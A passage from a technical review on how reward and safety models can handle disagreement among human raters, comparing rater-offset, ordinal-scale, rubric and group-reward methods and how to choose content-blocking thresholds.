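If each person makes only one comparison, an evenly divided pool could be people who don't care or two groups with strong opposing views. In later research, Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under certain assumptions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter requirement from another line of work, that people rank at least three responses.

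*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes using response times to estimate how strong people's preferences are. Its model assumes that all labellers need the same amount of evidence before they answer. If one group is more cautious and takes longer over everything, the model could wrongly attribute the extra time to weak preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Scoring responses by the low end of the predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on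 helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The hidden difference between raters in this test was their instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method would protect a minority of raters who see more harm.

Predicting a range introduces another identification problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that comparisons alone can't determine both the mean and the variance of each response's reward, so it adds coarse quality labels as anchors to set the scale.

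### Matching the correction to the explanation

Each explanation calls for a different correction, and each correction can do harm if the explanation is wrong.

| Raters differ in | Correction | Risk if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Subtract each rater's offset | Removes real harm that one group sees |
| Sensitivity | Weight raters by discrimination | Silences a group that ranks harm differently |
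| Harm seen in some content | Keep separate scores for raters or groups | Treats noise as a difference in views |

Subtracting each rater's offset is useful for single labels but unnecessary for comparisons. A lower threshold and a tendency to see more harm in everything can produce the same ratings, so subtracting the offset may also remove a difference in perception. In either case, a developer who subtracts it is deciding that the pool's average view should count.

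An offset also corrects a content-specific shift badly. Suppose a minority of raters sees 2.1 units more harm than the majority in a tenth of the content and agrees with the majority on the rest. Subtracting the minority's average offset of 0.21 leaves a gap of 1.89 on the disputed content and makes the minority look 0.21 units too lenient on everything else.

Separate group scores would preserve the disagreement in that case, but they are unreliable when each item has few ratings. Suppose two groups have the same views and each flag an item half the time. With three ratings from one group and two from the other, the difference between their observed flag rates has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. A model that treated each gap as a real difference would mostly learn noise.

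Developers should check any correction on individual items, because rankings of whole systems can hide its effects. *Whose Gold?* compared crowd workers with screened experts on 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. The two pools often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. A reward model learns from the individual judgments, so those disagreements could affect it even when the rankings match.

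### Methods that model raters, response scales or criteria

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models the raters. The method takes an existing reward model and predicts rater *j*'s score for a response with reward *r* as *α<sub>j</sub>r* + *β<sub>j</sub>*. It estimates the slope *α<sub>j</sub>* and offset *β<sub>j</sub>* from that person's own scores, then pulls both towards the pool's average. The weight on the person's own estimate is

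*ω* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *V*),

where *τ*² is the variance between raters and *V* is the sampling variance of the estimate. Suppose offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points and a single rating has a noise of 23 points. Someone whose scores average 20 points above the pool's would get an offset of about 10 after five ratings and about 16 after 20.

On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.52 to 23.33 points, or 8.58%. On the PLURIHARMS harm ratings it fell by 9.66%, which is some evidence that the method works on safety data. Most of the PRISM improvement came from offsets, which reduced the error by 7.46% when used alone, compared with 0.74% for slopes alone. Offsets helped even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, which suggests that the method mainly learns each person's average. On PLURIHARMS, offsets and slopes each made predictions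 worse when used alone, but improved them when combined.

As long as the slopes are positive, the correction can't change which of two responses a person is predicted to prefer, and accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. Raj also reports a training test in which the uncorrected reward broke down as the language model moved away from its starting point, while the corrected reward held up. A constant offset can't explain this difference. A smaller slope has the same effect as a lower *β*, so part of the benefit may have come from gentler training.

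PEBS needs enough data on each person to work well. It was worse than a single pooled correction at about three ratings per person and better at five. It helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, so Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when unusual views matter.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) model the response scale in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. Their raters said which response was better and by how much, on a seven-step scale from −3 to 3. The model learns cutoffs on the difference between the two responses' rewards, and "significantly better" requires a larger difference than "slightly better". With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, a reward model trained this way made 282 errors on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 433 for one trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry method.

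The average size of an error also fell, from 3.827 to 0.501 reward units. This comparison is less informative because the two models' rewards may not be on the same scale. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the common scale of their model's rewards and cutoffs is arbitrary unless training penalises large cutoffs. Such a penalty could shrink the errors without improving the judgments.

The model uses one set of cutoffs for all raters. A rater's general strictness still cancels out, but their habits with words like "significantly" do not. In a robustness test, shifting every label by one step hardly changed performance because the cutoffs adjusted. Shared cutoffs could not compensate in the same way if only one group of raters used stronger words.

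The method was tested on safety, but its training data did not focus on safety. The evidence that it improves safety judgments is mixed. Its main version had the best safety score of six methods in five of six comparisons on the RM-Bench benchmark, but in only two of six on RewardBench.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply the two-parameter model to the criteria in a rubric instead of to raters, so each criterion has its own difficulty and discrimination. They set the reward to the quality that best explains the full set of verdicts, given a bell-curve prior, rather than adding up points.

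With Qwen3.5-4B, the trained model satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on summed points. Using only half the criteria, chosen for how informative they were about quality, it came within 0.1 points of the summed-points model that used all of them. Two other base models showed no similar gain, with differences of −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run.

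This method has no rater term. A single language model, GPT-5.5, gave all the verdicts, and the rubrics covered medicine, science and general tasks, not safety. If the judge is strict about one criterion, the method will treat that criterion as difficult. The judge's blind spots will also pass into the reward.

Yazdani and colleagues distinguish how much a rubric criterion should count from how much it reveals about a response's overall quality. A rule against giving dangerous instructions may have little connection with clarity or completeness, so the model could give it a low discrimination and little influence. This is the same problem as down-weighting raters who recognise a different kind of harm. A developer could keep essential safety rules outside the quality score so that they don't lose influence this way.

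### Separate rewards for raters or groups

Separate rewards can preserve real disagreements that pooling would hide. In the 41% example, one group flags the response 20% of the time and another 90%. Li and colleagues found that adjusting safety models to people's average harm ratings helped little, while individual ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict a person's later answers.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough data from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that when preferences differ, one user's answers may say little about another's. Raj found that fitting each person separately, without pulling the estimates towards the average, took 20 ratings per person just to match the pooled correction. Shirali and colleagues point out that separate reward models for each person also need more computing power to train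 and more storage.

Group rewards need less data per person, but they assign an average view to people who may not share it. In PRISM, Raj tested whether six traits, including age, education and political orientation, predicted people's offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. A reward labelled "women's view" would therefore be a poor guide to most women's strictness. Clusters based on people's answers, like those in the study of racist comments, avoid demographic labels but need many ratings from each person.

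A system that must give everyone the same answer still has to combine the separate rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted idea of safety matters more than personal preference. They show that, for comparison data, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives a well-defined result. This rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off group, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of each group's scale. Shirali and colleagues recommend weighting each group by its share of users.

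Even averaging rewards across groups requires a common unit. If one group's choices have a slope of 2 and another's have a slope of 1, the first group may feel more strongly or may answer more consistently. Averaging the fitted rewards gives the first group more influence in both cases. Rescaling the rewards to the same spread gives the groups equal influence but erases any real difference in how strongly they feel.

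Safe/unsafe labels allow other rules because flag rates share a scale from 0% to 100%. For the response above, the average across raters is 41%, the larger group's rate is 20% and the highest group rate is 90%. A rule that blocks anything flagged by most members of any group would block this response. Such a rule protects a minority that recognises a hidden harm, but if the groups differ only in threshold, it gives the strictest group a veto.

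### Choosing the final threshold

The threshold at which a system blocks content is a policy decision, whichever rater model fits best. A developer that blocks responses with a pooled flag rate above 50% would allow the response in the 41% example, while one that sets the threshold at 30% would block it. The right choice depends on how bad missed harm and needless blocking are, and for whom. Sunkavalli makes a similar point about essay marking, where a pass mark makes a judge's severity matter more than whether the judge ranks essays correctly.

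Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how one company chose between two safety classifiers with very different thresholds. One classifier flagged 87 of 7,795 questions from PRISM, and the other flagged 1,052. Their kappa was 0.09, mostly because of this difference in flag rates. Even if the stricter classifier had flagged every question that the lenient one did, kappa would have been only 0.13.

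To choose between the classifiers, Kraus and Kroll selected 50 questions that only the stricter one had flagged. They asked 80 people who resembled the product's users whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Most answers leaned towards yes, so the researchers recommended the stricter classifier.

Consulting users was sensible, but the survey did not cover whether the system should refuse these questions. Someone may agree that a question about religion calls for a personal opinion and still want the chatbot to discuss it. In a more direct study, people would have said which questions to block and seen how many legitimate questions each threshold would stop.
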